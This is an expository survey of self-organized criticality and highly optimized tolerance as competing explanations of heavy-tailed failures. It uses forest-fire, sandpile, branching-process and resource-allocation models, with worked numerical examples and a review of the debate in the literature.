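# Highly Optimized Tolerance and Self-Organized Criticality as Explanations of Fragility

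## Heavy-tailed losses and the two meanings of fragility

Self-organized criticality (SOC) and highly optimized tolerance (HOT) are two explanations of why some systems suffer mostly small failures and occasionally an enormous one. Forest fires are the standard example, and researchers have applied the same ideas to blackouts, epidemics, earthquakes and traffic jams. Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld (1987), in *Self-Organized Criticality*, proposed that such systems move on their own into a state in which a small disturbance may die out at once or spread through the whole system. Carlson and Doyle (1999), in *Highly optimized tolerance*, proposed that large losses remain after a designer, or natural selection, has concentrated limited protection where trouble was likely.

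### Power laws and the tail exponent

The losses discussed here are distributed more like city populations than like human heights. Heights, like many quantities, have a typical value, and the tallest man on record was less than five times as tall as the shortest. City populations vary far more. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* puts the ratio between the largest and smallest American towns at 150,000 or more.

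A distribution of losses is a power law when the chance of a loss of at least size l falls as a fixed power of l:

P(loss ≥ l) = (l / m)^(−α)

Here m is the smallest loss to which the rule applies, and α is the tail exponent. A smaller α means a heavier tail. Real data seldom follow the rule for small losses, so a claim that losses "follow a power law" is normally about losses above some m. Doubling the size multiplies the chance by 2^(−α), whether the step is from 1 hectare to 2 or from 10,000 to 20,000. Physicists also call the power law scale-free because of this property, which Newman proves no other distribution has.

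The formula above is cumulative, since it counts every loss of at least a given size. Much of the literature instead reports the exponent of the density, which describes how probability is spread over losses close to a given size. The density is the steepness of the cumulative curve and falls as l to the power −(α + 1), so its exponent is always one more than the tail exponent. Newman's review uses density exponents. Its 1.80 for the intensity of wars, measured in battle deaths per 10,000 people in the countries involved, corresponds to a tail exponent of 0.80, and its 2.30 for American cities corresponds to 1.30. Confusing the two forms is a serious mistake, because an error of one unit can make a distribution with no finite average look fairly tame.

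A comparison of two hypothetical regions, each with 10,000 fires, illustrates the effect of a small exponent. In both regions, every fire burns at least 1 hectare and the average fire burns 6. Fire sizes in the first region follow a power law with α = 1.2. In the second, the area burned beyond the first hectare follows an exponential distribution, the standard thin-tailed case, so the chance that a fire exceeds a given size halves with about every 3.5 additional hectares.

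| | Power law, α = 1.2 | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| Average fire | 6 ha | 6 ha |
| Median fire | 1.8 ha | 4.5 ha |
| Chance that a fire reaches 100 ha | 1 in 250 | 1 in 400 million |
| Size that one fire in 10,000 reaches | about 2,150 ha | 47 ha |
| Long-run share of all damage from the largest 1% of fires | 46% | 5% |

The two regions have the same expected damage, but the typical fire in the power-law region is less than half the size of the typical fire in the exponential region, so on most days the power-law region looks safer. Its past fires are also a poor guide to how large a fire can get. If the record grows from 10,000 fires to 100,000, the size that one fire on the record can be expected to reach rises nearly sevenfold in the power-law region, to about 14,700 hectares. In the exponential region, it rises by 11 or 12 hectares.

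Newman's formula for this concentration of damage, rewritten in terms of the tail exponent α, says that the largest fraction q of events accounts for a share q^((α−1)/α) of the total, provided α is above 1. The top 1% of events do 10% of the damage when α is 2, 22% when it is 1.5, and 66% when it is 1.1. At α = 1 and below, the average becomes infinite. Newman's figures for wars and solar flares both fall in this range. Any actual record still has a finite average, but that average keeps jumping as the record gets longer, because a single new event can outweigh everything before it. In practice the loss always has an upper limit. A forest fire, for example, cannot burn more trees than the forest has.

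A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extremes are more likely than an exponential would allow. The power law is the simplest example. Marković and Gros (2013) point out in *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* that other heavy-tailed distributions, such as the log-normal, can look like a power law over a limited range. Newman lists American wildfires among the quantities that do not follow a pure power law, though they may follow one with an upper cutoff.

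### A forest on a grid

Both accounts use the same toy model, which physicists call site percolation. Each cell of a large square grid independently holds a tree with probability p and is otherwise bare. Two trees are neighbours if their cells share a side, and a cluster is a set of trees connected through neighbours. A spark then lands on a random cell. If the cell is bare, nothing happens. If it holds a tree, that tree's whole cluster burns, and the fire stops at the bare cells around it.

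At p = 0.3 most trees stand alone or in twos and threes, and every fire is tiny. At p = 0.9 nearly all the trees belong to one cluster that spans the grid, and almost any spark destroys the forest. The change is abrupt and comes at a critical density of about 0.593, where a local fire can first cross the whole system. Mathematicians know the critical density exactly for some other grids, but have only numerical estimates for this one. Ziff (2011), in *Results for a critical threshold, the correction-to-scaling exponent and susceptibility amplitude ratio*, lists more than three decades of these estimates, starting with 0.48 from 1960, and settles on 0.59274602.

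Exactly at the critical density, cluster sizes follow a power law. Newman's argument starts from the average size of the cluster around a random cell, which on an infinite grid goes to infinity as p reaches the critical value. The size of a single cell is then the only scale left, so the big clusters look statistically the same when the map is redrawn with cells four times as large. A power law is the only distribution that keeps its form under such a change of scale.

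The tail exponent is also known, and is only about 0.055. The number of clusters of size s falls as s to the power −187/91, an exact value that *Site percolation on square and simple cubic lattices with extended neighborhoods* (2020) uses as a benchmark for its simulations. A spark is s times as likely to hit a given cluster of s trees as a given single tree, so the chance that it burns exactly s trees falls as s to the power −96/91. Summing over all sizes of at least s gives the chance that it burns at least s trees, which falls as s to the power −5/91. Raising s by a factor of about 300,000 only halves this chance, so the edge of the grid is effectively the only limit on a fire in the critical forest.

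In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, a short companion letter to their 1999 paper, Carlson and Doyle define the yield as the average density of trees still standing after one spark, which is the density planted minus the average fraction of the grid burnt. Suppose a grid of 100 cells holds 60 trees, 40 in one cluster and 20 standing alone, and the spark is equally likely to land on any cell. It burns 40 trees with probability 0.4 and one tree with probability 0.2. The average loss is 16.2 trees, so the yield is 0.60 − 0.162, or about 0.44.

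In a large random forest below the critical density, fires burn a negligible share of the grid, so the yield almost equals the density. Above the critical density, the probability that the spark hits the giant cluster equals that cluster's share of the grid. A hit burns the whole cluster, so the expected loss is the square of that share. At a density of 0.9, the giant cluster covers almost 0.9 of the grid, and the yield is roughly 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09. The yield is highest at the critical density, where it is about 0.59, so planting beyond that density leaves the owner with fewer trees.

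That limit applies only to random planting, and density matters much less when the owner chooses where to leave gaps. Suppose the owner plants the same grid of 100 cells except for one row and one column, which divide the forest into blocks of 16, 20, 20 and 25 trees. The forest now has 81 trees, 21 more than before, and the average loss is (16² + 20² + 20² + 25²)/100, or 16.8. The risk is almost the same as before, and the yield rises to 0.64.

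### Two things called fragility

"Fragile" can describe two different problems with a system, and much of the debate over SOC and HOT is hard to follow unless one distinguishes them.

In one sense, a system is fragile if an ordinary trigger, under ordinary conditions, can cause a very large loss. Bak and colleagues describe a grid of pendulums joined by weak springs, each close to tipping over. An ordinary small push may move only one pendulum or start an avalanche, depending on where it lands. The tail exponent of the loss distribution measures this kind of fragility, and we can estimate it from a long enough record of losses.

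The other complaint is that performance collapses when conditions differ from those expected. Sparks may start falling in new places, or the system may have a flaw that nobody allowed for. In the forest of four blocks, if one extra tree grows in the bare column between the block of 16 and one of the blocks of 20, the two blocks become a single cluster of 37. The average loss then rises from 16.8 trees to 23.9, an increase of more than 40%. No record of past fires, however long, would have revealed this risk, because the gap was intact when those fires occurred. To detect this kind of fragility, one has to change the system or its conditions, or know how the system is built.

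A system can have either kind of fragility without the other. The random forest at the critical density has the first kind, heavy-tailed losses, to an extreme degree, but not the second. Moving the sparks does not change its distribution of fire sizes, because every part of the forest is on average like every other. Carlson and Doyle give a laboratory example of the second kind without heavy-tailed losses. Water in a straight, smooth pipe can flow without turbulence at Reynolds numbers (a measure of how strongly a flow tends towards turbulence) of up to 100,000, whereas flow in rough and twisting pipes becomes turbulent below 1,000. The smooth pipe carries much more water for the same pressure, but slight roughness of the wall or a vibration can disrupt the flow.

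SOC is mainly an account of the first kind of fragility. Bak and colleagues even present the critical state as robust, in that its statistics hardly depend on the details of the model. HOT is meant to explain both kinds together. The arrangement that keeps expected losses low also leaves room for a few large ones and fails when the expectations are wrong. Such systems are usually called "robust yet fragile", meaning that they tolerate the disturbances they were designed or selected for but are highly sensitive to others. Alderson and Doyle (2010) later generalized the point in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, arguing that complexity in technology and biology exists mainly to provide robustness, but can itself create new fragility.

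### The dispute

In a 1987 paper, Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld proposed SOC as the common mechanism behind fractal shapes in nature and flicker noise, a slow, irregular fluctuation found in everything from resistors to the flow of the Nile. They illustrated it with a sandpile. Pruessner, in *The Physics of Fractals*, dates the field from that paper. SOC was appealing because critical points normally require someone to tune a temperature or a density to exactly the right value, whereas an SOC system reaches its critical point without outside tuning. In 1999 Carlson, a physicist, and Doyle, a control theorist, replied that organisms and advanced technologies are nothing like random grids. When they added design to the percolation and sandpile models, power laws still appeared, at densities well above the critical one. A power law alone was therefore not evidence of criticality. Carlson and Doyle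 even called power laws the least consequential of the features that mark a HOT system.

The two accounts are not the only possible explanations. Marković and Gros describe a third family of models, in which the outside drive and the internal response compete on similar time scales. Newman reports the conventional view that different power laws have different causes. Carlson and Doyle also note a case between the two accounts. A designer who could adjust only the density of a random forest would reach the critical point by optimizing yield, because yield peaks there.

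The questions on which SOC and HOT part are these:

- What brings the system to its present state? On SOC, its own dynamics do, from almost any starting point. On HOT, it is optimization for yield against an expected distribution of sparks.
- Where does the system sit? SOC places it at the critical point. HOT places it above, and allows power laws over a range of densities.
- What does it look like inside? An SOC system has ragged, fractal clusters, and one typical arrangement is as good as another. A HOT system has compact regions behind well-defined barriers, an arrangement that chance would almost never produce.
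- How much do the details matter? Under SOC, moving the sparks or altering a few cells should change little. Under HOT it may change everything.

To test whether a system is HOT, Carlson and Doyle propose rearranging a small part of it or swapping some of its specialized parts for random ones. If its behaviour then changes radically, the system is probably HOT.

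## Self-organized criticality: systems that drift to a critical point

A random forest on a grid is critical only if its tree density is almost exactly 0.593. Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld argued that many natural systems reach their critical point without such tuning. Sand, stress or fuel builds up slowly and escapes in sudden bursts. The build-up pushes the system towards its critical point, and the bursts bring it back whenever it goes too far. In *25 Years of Self-Organized Criticality* (2015), a review by physicists sympathetic to the idea, Watkins, Pruessner and colleagues find the clearest statement of it in a 1989 paper by Bak and Kan Chen, which applies the claim to open, spatially extended systems that dissipate energy and are driven slowly.

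If systems can reach a critical point without tuning, critical behaviour could be common. Some experimenters have adjusted the temperature in zero gravity to reach a critical point, but no comparable tuning could explain why earthquakes, solar flares and rain showers all look critical. Self-organized criticality also implies that a catastrophe needs no special cause. Bak and Maya Paczuski concluded in 1995 that no "quick-fix" could stabilize such a system. In *Non-Equilibrium Economics*, Bouchaud (2026) suggests that economies may drift towards fragile states in the same way, which would explain why small shocks seem to produce large business cycles, though he admits that there is no "smoking gun" yet.

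### The sandpile

The standard model is a square grid on which each cell holds some number of grains. It has four rules:

1. Drop one grain on a randomly chosen cell.
2. If a cell holds four or more grains, it topples: it loses four, and each of its four neighbours gains one.
3. Grains that cross the edge of the grid are lost.
4. Keep toppling until every cell holds three grains or fewer. Only then drop the next grain.

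An avalanche is all the topplings that follow from one dropped grain. Here is a small one on a grid of nine cells, started by a grain landing in the centre. Each column after the second shows the pile after the named cell topples.

```
start    grain    centre   top      middle   top
         added             middle   right    right

1 3 2    1 3 2    1 4 2    2 0 3    2 0 4    2 1 0
2 3 3    2 4 3    3 0 4    3 1 4    3 2 0    3 2 1
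0 2 1    0 2 1    0 3 1    0 3 1    0 3 2    0 3 2
```

One grain caused four topplings and sent four grains over the edge, so the pile shrank from 17 grains to 14. A grain dropped on any of the six cells, out of nine, that held fewer than three grains at the start would have caused no topplings. Fey, Levine and Wilson (2009) note in *Driving Sandpiles to Criticality and Beyond* that the order of toppling does not affect the final pile.

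Toppling in the interior conserves grains, so the pile can lose them only at the edge. While the pile is sparse, avalanches die out quickly and almost every new grain stays. As it fills, avalanches travel further and more grains fall off. The average height stops rising when one grain leaves, on average, for each grain added.

On a large grid, that balance requires very large avalanches. A grain dropped far from the edge can leave only after many topplings, and it moves at random because topplings push grains equally in all directions. Crossing L cells at random takes on the order of L² steps. The average avalanche must therefore grow in proportion to the area of the grid, so avalanches cannot have a fixed typical size.

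The pile settles at an average height of 17/8, or 2.125 grains per cell. This is higher than the 1.5 expected if a cell were equally likely to hold zero, one, two or three grains, because a pile that has been running for a long time can no longer reach many of the sparser arrangements. Two neighbouring cells, for example, can never both be empty, because a cell becomes empty only by toppling, which gives its neighbour a grain. The arrangements that remain possible are all equally likely, and 17/8 is their average height. The physicist Peter Grassberger guessed this value almost twenty years before anyone proved it. *Return probability for the loop-erased random walk and mean height in sandpile* (2011) contains a proof, but gives the value as 25/8 because heights there run from one to four.

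An average of 2.125 also means that the typical cell is not about to topple. Watkins and colleagues stress this because "critical" is easy to misread. In a one-dimensional sandpile, nearly every cell is at its threshold, but they regard that case as a trivial exception. A two-dimensional pile is critical when an added grain may do nothing or may set off an avalanche of any size, up to that of the whole pile.

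### A forest that regrows

Barbara Drossel and Franz Schwabl published their forest-fire model in 1992. Each bare cell grows a tree with a small probability p per time step. Lightning strikes each cell with a much smaller probability f, and if it hits a tree, the whole cluster of trees connected to it burns down at once. The ratio θ = p/f is the average number of attempts to grow a tree between lightning strikes.

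*Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (Chen and Prokopenko, 2024) describes tree growth and lightning as opposing forces. In a sparse forest, lightning mostly strikes bare ground or tiny clusters, so the trees multiply. Once the forest is dense enough for clusters to join across long distances, a single strike can burn a large part of it, and regrowth starts from a low density.

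In the long run, as many trees burn as grow. Each lightning strike comes after θ attempts to grow a tree, and an attempt succeeds only on a bare cell, so the average strike burns (1 − ρ)θ trees, where ρ is the density of the forest. In the largest simulation in *Critical Behaviour of the Drossel-Schwabl Forest Fire Model* (Grassberger, 2002), θ was 256,000 and ρ was about 0.41, so the average strike burned about 151,000 trees. This average includes strikes that hit bare ground and burned nothing. As lightning becomes rarer, the average fire size grows without limit.

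### Why the driving must be slow

In both models, each disturbance ends before anything else happens. If grains kept falling during an avalanche, avalanches would merge into constant motion, with no separate events to measure. The forest model also requires lightning to be rare compared with tree growth. Frequent strikes would burn small clusters of trees before they could join into clusters big enough to fuel large fires. *Self-organization without conservation* (2009) contrasts this double separation of time scales with the single one in sandpiles.

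*Driving, conservation and absorbing states in sandpiles* states the condition mathematically. Let h be the rate at which grains arrive and ε the rate at which the pile loses them through toppling. A steady state requires ε to be larger than h. Critical behaviour appears when first h and then ε goes to zero.

Some critics replied that slow driving is itself a form of tuning, because someone has to hold back the next grain until the avalanche is over. The literature came to call this overseer a "babysitter" or a "farmer". Watkins and colleagues count something as tuning only if it requires setting a parameter to one specific finite value. Slow driving does not require that, because any rate far below the speed of an avalanche will do. This seems a good answer for the sandpile, and for real systems such as solar flares, where energy builds up slowly and escapes fast. It is less convincing for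 the forest, which needs a second separation of time scales. Watkins and colleagues concede that this second separation amounts to carefully adjusting parameters.

### The branching ratio

A simpler model leaves out the grid and tracks only how failures cause other failures. Corral and Font-Clos (2012), in *Criticality and self-organization in branching processes*, explain it with dominoes arranged in a tree, where each falling domino may knock over the next ones. The seismologist Michio Otsuka used such a model for earthquakes in the early 1970s. Francis Galton and Henry Watson had studied the same mathematics a century earlier to learn why prominent families die out.

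The branching ratio m is the average number of further failures that one failure directly causes. If a cascade starts with one failure, the expected number of new failures in round t is m^t. If m is below one, this number shrinks each round and the average cascade contains 1/(1 − m) failures in total. If m is above one, a cascade may go on forever. If m is exactly one, every cascade eventually ends, but the average size is infinite.

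Zapperi, Lauritsen and Stanley (1995), in *Self-Organized Branching Processes*, work out the distribution of sizes for a case in which each failure causes two more with probability p and none otherwise, so that m = 2p. For large cascades, the density of sizes S is

P(S) ≈ C × S^(−3/2) × exp(−S/S_c), with S_c = −2 / ln[4p(1 − p)]

where C hardly changes near the critical point. The exponential factor makes cascades much larger than S_c very rare. Close to the critical point, S_c is about 2/(1 − m)². At a branching ratio of 0.9, the average cascade has 10 failures and the cutoff is about 200. At 0.99 the average is 100 and the cutoff about 20,000. At one the cutoff disappears and leaves a pure power law with a density exponent of 3/2, which is a tail exponent of 0.5.

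So far, someone has to set m to 1. Zapperi and colleagues removed this need by adding an edge to the system. They stop each cascade after n rounds and count the failures in the last round, σ, as units that leave the system. After each cascade, p changes by (1 − σ)/N, where N is the number of sites in the tree. The average of σ is m^n. With n = 10 and m = 0.9, an average of about 0.35 units leave for each unit that enters, so p rises. With m = 1.1, about 2.6 units leave and p falls. Inflow and outflow balance only at m = 1, and simulations that started on either side of this value converged to it. The remaining fluctuations were smaller in larger systems.

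The result depends on units leaving only at the edge. A follow-up with the same main title, *Self-organized branching processes*, also allows units to disappear during the cascade, and the system then settles below the critical point. The edge-only condition is a serious restriction because many real systems lose energy or load everywhere.

The exponent is less sensitive to the details. *A universal route from avalanches in mean-field models with random fields* (2025) derives the same kind of branching process from models of magnets and of breaking fibre bundles. All these models leave out geometry. A cascade in a branching process never returns to a place it has already hit, but on a flat grid it often does. According to *Scale Invariant Avalanches* (2011), the 3/2 exponent holds on lattices only above four dimensions.

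### Predictions other than a power law

Many mechanisms produce power laws, so testing SOC requires other predictions. Bak and his colleagues were mainly interested in correlations between events far apart in space and time, which should weaken only as a power law as the separation grows. Watkins and colleagues point out that researchers first used event sizes as a substitute for these correlations, which are much harder to measure, and that many later researchers overlooked the difference.

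Large events should also have fractal shapes. If a fire burned a solid disc, doubling its radius would multiply the number of burnt trees by four. For a cluster at the critical density of the random forest, the factor is only about 3.7, because the cluster has holes of all sizes. This corresponds to a fractal dimension of 1.89, compared with 2 for a solid disc.

No particular layout should be needed, since all the arrangements open to the sandpile in its steady state are equally likely.

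Tails should be steeper in higher dimensions. The tail exponent for fires in the critical random forest is 0.055 in two dimensions, and the exponent for the branching process, which describes the high-dimensional limit, is 0.5. An exponent well above 0.5 would therefore be hard to explain with the simplest versions of SOC.

Moving the sparks should hardly change the distribution of fire sizes. Sinha-Ray and Jensen tested a similar claim in *Forest-fire models as a bridge between different paradigms in Self-Organized Criticality*. They removed random lightning and gave each tree a counter, so that the tree caught fire when its counter reached a fixed value. The statistics matched those of the original model in detail.

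How an event starts should also be a poor predictor of how large it will become. Bak and Tang wrote that a rupture in their model earthquakes almost dies out several times, and that its survival depends on minor details of the crust far from where it began.

### Problems with the sandpile

Marković and Gros report that changing the toppling rule of a sandpile model frequently changes its exponents. If toppling depends on the slope between cells instead of their height, the exponents may change or critical behaviour may disappear. SOC researchers had hoped, based on the physics of phase transitions, that exponents would not depend on such details.

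The original sandpile does not have one clear exponent. Marković and Gros need a tail exponent of about 0.15 to fit its small avalanches and 0.31 to fit its large ones. Mathematicians have proved power laws for "waves", which are parts of an avalanche in which no cell topples more than once, but not for whole avalanches. Later work also found that the sandpile does not produce the flicker noise that Bak and colleagues set out to explain. The power of its fluctuations is inversely proportional to the square of the frequency, whereas the power of flicker noise is roughly inversely proportional to the frequency itself.

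Defenders reply that the sandpile was an unlucky first example. Watkins and colleagues prefer the Manna model, in which a cell with two grains sends them to randomly chosen neighbours. Its exponents are the same on different lattices and in a large family of other models. One of these is the Oslo model of a rice pile, which agrees well with experiments on real rice, whereas experiments on real sand had found no robust scaling. On this view, self-organization to a critical point is still possible, but it is no longer expected in almost any slowly driven system with thresholds. Watkins and colleagues accept that nobody has a complete list of sufficient conditions for SOC, and that it is unclear why SOC is so rarely seen if it should occur under generic conditions.

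A more basic question is whether the sandpile goes to a critical point at all. In the late 1990s, Ronald Dickman and colleagues proposed testing this with a version of the pile that has closed edges and receives no new grains, so that its density is fixed. Below some threshold density all activity dies out, and above it the toppling never stops. If SOC is right, the open pile should settle at exactly this threshold. Fey and colleagues simulated closed grids of up to 16,384 cells on a side and found a threshold of 2.125288, against 2.125 for the open pile. The gap, about one part in 7,000, is too small to measure in a real system. But it means the open pile keeps changing after it reaches the threshold, contrary to what Bak and colleagues had claimed.

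The claim does hold for another model, activated random walk, in which particles wander at random, fall asleep when alone, and wake up when another particle arrives. In *The density conjecture for activated random walk*, Hoffman, Johnson and Junge (2024) proved that the open and closed versions have the same critical density on a line. In *The hockey-stick conjecture for activated random walk* (2024), they then proved that the density rises steadily as particles are added until it reaches the critical value, and stays there. They describe this as the first rigorous confirmation that a sandpile model behaves as Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld imagined. The theorem covers only one dimension and does not address the sizes of avalanches.

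### Problems with the forest

The forest-fire model has a more serious problem, because its early results did not hold up in larger simulations. Those results suggested clean power laws and a tree density that would level off at about 0.408 as lightning became rarer. Grassberger ran the model on grids of up to 65,536 cells on a side. Above a θ of about 10,000, the density exceeded the old formula's prediction by up to 100 standard deviations, and it was still rising at the largest θ he simulated. The tail exponent was 0.19 or 0.11, depending on which part of the curve he used. He concluded that all the earlier scaling laws were probably transient. He guessed that the density eventually reaches 0.5927, the critical density of the random forest, but by a crude extrapolation this would take a θ of about 10^40.

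His simulations also show that the forest is a patchwork, which is why it does not behave like a critical random forest. Each patch has a roughly uniform density because its trees have regrown since the same fire, and most patches are far below or far above the critical density. Fires vary in size largely because patches do. Mid-sized fires typically burn one patch and are nearly solid, with a fractal dimension of about 1.98. The largest fires spread from patch to patch and are more ragged than critical clusters.

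Pruessner and Jensen (2002), in *Broken scaling in the Forest Fire Model*, reached a similar conclusion from the sizes of all clusters, burnt or not. If the model were critical, the size-distribution curves for different values of θ would have the same shape after rescaling. Each curve has a dip followed by a bump, and no choice of exponent lines up both. *Self-organization without conservation* also concludes that the steady state is not critical, and extends the doubt to models in general that do not conserve what they pass on. The forest fire model is one of these because fire destroys trees, whereas toppling in a sandpile preserves grains.

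Palmieri and Jensen (2020), in *The Forest Fire Model*, accept most of this but still defend the model. They confirm the anomalous rise in density and warn that data can appear to follow a scaling law over one range of θ and depart from it over the next. They also agree that today's computers cannot determine the model's ultimate behaviour. But they estimate that reaching the critical density would take a θ of 10^37, which is irrelevant to any real system. At the sizes that matter, the forest's density varies within a broad region near 0.4, where large fires begin to appear, and fire sizes roughly follow a power law. Studies of rainfall and brain activity have found a similarly broad region instead of the sharp point that theory would predict. Palmieri and Jensen therefore count the imperfect scaling in the model's favour, because real data are imperfect in the same way.

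This is a reasonable defence of the model as a description, but it weakens SOC as an explanation. The original theory made precise predictions because a critical point has definite exponents. A broad region with approximate power laws is compatible with a much wider range of data, so a good fit is weaker evidence. The forest-fire model still shows that slow growth and rare sparks can produce fires of widely varying sizes without any design, but it does not show that they do so by bringing the forest to a critical point.

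## Highly optimized tolerance: protection placed where trouble is expected

HOT describes systems that a designer or natural selection has arranged to lose as little as possible with limited resources, unlike the self-organized forest, which nobody manages. Its simplest version, the probability-loss-resource (PLR) model, has no grid and no spreading fire. Doyle and Carlson (2000) introduced it in *Power Laws, Highly Optimized Tolerance, and Generalized Source Coding* as a problem of allocating limited resources that one can solve with pen and paper. The model produces heavy-tailed losses although it has no critical point.

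### Dividing the budget

Suppose that disturbances come in several kinds. Kind i strikes with probability p_i and causes a loss l_i. A designer can shrink that loss by spending an amount r_i of some resource, such as firebreaks, on protection against it. The designer has R to spend in total and wants the smallest expected loss:

minimize J = Σ p_i l_i, with Σ r_i ≤ R

The model relates loss to protection by

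l_i = (c/b)(r_i^(−b) − 1)

An r_i of 1 is full protection, with no loss, and the loss grows without limit as r_i approaches zero. The constant c sets the unit of loss. The exponent b determines how steeply losses rise when protection is thin, where halving the protection multiplies the loss by about 2^b.

To find the best division, consider a sliver of extra budget. Spent on kind i, it lowers l_i at the rate c r_i^(−(1+b)), and so lowers the expected loss at p_i times that rate. At the optimum this gain must be the same for every kind. Otherwise the designer could do better by moving a little budget from a kind where it achieves less to one where it achieves more. If λ is the common rate, then

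p_i c r_i^(−(1+b)) = λ, so r_i = (c p_i / λ)^(1/(1+b))

Protection is therefore proportional to p_i^(1/(1+b)). The requirement that the shares add up to R fixes λ:

r_i = R p_i^(1/(1+b)) / S, where S = Σ p_j^(1/(1+b))

Substituting this into the loss formula gives

l_i = (c/b)[(S/R)^b p_i^(−b/(1+b)) − 1]

For large losses the −1 hardly matters, and l_i is proportional to p_i^(−b/(1+b)). With b = 2, an event a thousand times rarer than another gets a tenth of the protection and does a hundred times the damage. Rare events are large in this model because the designer correctly put more resources into protecting against more common ones.

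### A worked example

For example, with b = 2, c = 2 and a budget of 1, the loss is 1/r² − 1. Three kinds of fire have probabilities 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01. The cube roots of these probabilities are 0.965, 0.448 and 0.215, and each kind's share of the budget is its cube root divided by the sum of all three.

| | Common | Occasional | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Share of budget | 0.593 | 0.275 | 0.132 |
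| Loss when it happens | 1.85 | 12.2 | 56.2 |
| Contribution to expected loss | 1.66 | 1.10 | 0.56 |

The expected loss is 3.3. If the budget were split equally, every fire would cause a loss of 8, so tailoring the protection cuts the expected loss by more than half. The designer spends 13% of the budget on the rare fire, which accounts for only 1% of fires, but it still does 30 times as much damage as the common one.

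Swapping the first and last probabilities without moving the protection raises the expected loss to about 52, while the equal split still gives 8. The tailored plan, which was 4.7 better than the equal split under the original probabilities, is now about 44 worse. This agrees with Doyle and Carlson's general remark that a mistake about the probabilities can cause a loss of up to roughly the size of the largest event.

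A complete reversal is an extreme mistake. In the PLR model, smaller errors in estimating known risks do little harm as long as the designer has the order of magnitude right. If the rare fire has a probability of 0.02 instead of 0.01, and the common one is less likely by the same amount, the old plan gives an expected loss of 3.87, compared with 3.75 for a plan made for the true probabilities. The rare fire has to be nearly ten times as likely as the designer thought before the equal split is the better choice.

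A highly optimized system has no protection against a disturbance it was not designed for, so only the size of the system limits the loss. Doyle and Carlson mention new viruses and invasive species, against which the existing defences may do nothing.

### The dimension of what burns

The exponent b equals the number of dimensions of the region being divided. Suppose a forester divides a square forest into equal square patches, and every fire burns one patch. Halving the side of the patches doubles the total length of firebreak and cuts the burnt area to a quarter, so loss is proportional to r^(−2) and b = 2. More generally, patches with d dimensions have barriers with d − 1 dimensions. The amount of barrier per unit of forest is inversely proportional to the width of a patch, and the loss is proportional to the width to the power d, so b = d.

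Doyle and Carlson's one-dimensional case is a mid-1990s website, treated as a single long document cut into linked files. Readers wait longer for longer files, so shorter files are better. But each cut needs a link, which takes up space and attention and makes the site harder to manage. Doubling the number of cuts halves the length of the files, so b = 1. If every file instead links to every other, the number of links grows as the square of the number of files, and b falls to 1/2.

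As b approaches zero, the loss formula becomes l_i = −c log r_i. The problem is then how to encode messages in as few digits as possible, which Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, posed in the 1940s. The events are symbols, the loss is the length of a symbol's code word, and the budget comes from the need to decode without ambiguity. If no code word may be the beginning of another, a binary word of length l uses up a fraction 2^(−l) of the available code space, and by Kraft's inequality the total cannot exceed 1.

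For example, suppose four symbols occur with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The code words 0, 10, 110 and 111 use the whole budget (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1), and each symbol's share of the budget equals its probability. The average length is 1.75 digits, compared with 2 for a code with words of equal length. In general, the smallest achievable average is the entropy of the source, −Σ p_i log p_i. HOT can fairly be called a generalization of Shannon's theory in the limited sense that the same optimization covers both.

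The dimension also determines how heavy the tail is. When one event is a thousand times rarer than another, its loss is about ten binary digits larger if b = 0, 32 times as large if b = 1, and 100 times as large if b = 2. Data compression, where b = 0, is the one case without a power law. Elsewhere HOT implies heavier tails in higher dimensions, the opposite of the trend in percolation and the standard SOC models. This difference is useful because one can check the direction of the trend without trusting any particular exponent. Doyle and Carlson found some support for HOT in web traffic. Data from 1995, when most sites were still documents cut into pieces, fitted b = 1, and later data, from a web with more links, had a steeper tail. However, the web changed in many other ways during those years.

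### A forest that someone planted

The PLR model assumes that the designer can protect against each kind of event separately. On a grid, one firebreak protects many trees, and the best layout is not obvious. Carlson and Doyle studied this case first. They used the forest of trees and bare cells, where random planting gives a yield of at most about 0.59.

They started with an empty grid of 32 by 32 cells and added trees one at a time, each in the cell that gave the highest expected yield at that step. Programmers call this procedure greedy because it never revises an earlier choice to get a better final result. Sparks were most likely in the upper left corner and became rarer in both directions, following the tail of a bell curve. A spark in that corner was roughly 10^20 times as likely as one in the opposite corner.

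The forest's yield kept rising past the critical density of 0.593, reached more than 0.9, and fell only at a much higher density, when there was no room left for firebreaks. In the finished forest, bare cells were concentrated where sparks were likely, so small patches of trees surrounded the dangerous corner and large solid ones filled the safe areas. At densities somewhat below the best one, the corner had a checkerboard of single trees. Fire sizes had a power-law tail at these lower densities too, whereas a random forest has one only at the critical point.

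The result does not depend on this particular procedure. When Carlson and Doyle allowed only straight firebreaks across the whole grid and had a computer search for the best number and positions, the tail was again a power law. In a later letter, they varied the amount of design on a 64-by-64 grid. At each step the program picked D empty cells at random and planted a tree in the best one, so that D = 1 is random planting and larger values approach the full greedy search. A little design was enough to move the forest away from critical behaviour. This matters for biology because natural selection compares a few variants at a time and never searches all possible organisms.

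A forester who doesn't know where the sparks will fall can still do much better than random planting. On the 32 by 32 grid, leaving two evenly spaced rows and two evenly spaced columns bare divides the forest into nine blocks of 100 trees. The yield is then at least 0.78 wherever the sparks land. Knowing where they will fall adds roughly another 0.12.

Even this advantage disappears on larger grids. Manning, Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, describe this as a pathology of the lattice model. A firebreak one cell wide takes up a smaller share of the forest as the grid grows. With 10,000 cells on a side and a bare row and column every 100 cells, the firebreaks occupy about 2% of the land and no fire burns more than 0.01% of it. The yield is close to 0.98 for any distribution of sparks. Taken literally, the model implies that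 foresters could eliminate large fires almost for free. Real firebreaks cost money to cut and maintain, so later HOT models assign them a cost or limit their number. Without a cost or limit, the optimal design would leave no part of the forest poorly protected, and the model would not produce a heavy tail or fragility.

### The four claimed features

Carlson and Doyle attribute four features to HOT systems:

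1. High yields, which are robust to the uncertainty that the designer allowed for.
2. Extreme sensitivity to design flaws and to disturbances that nobody anticipated.
3. Specialized, structured layouts.
4. Power-law distributions of losses.

A random forest at the critical density has only the fourth. Computer networks are one of their examples of a system with all four. A network carries a great deal of traffic through carefully organized routers and protocols, and it tolerates the loss of a router or a line, but a software bug can bring it down.

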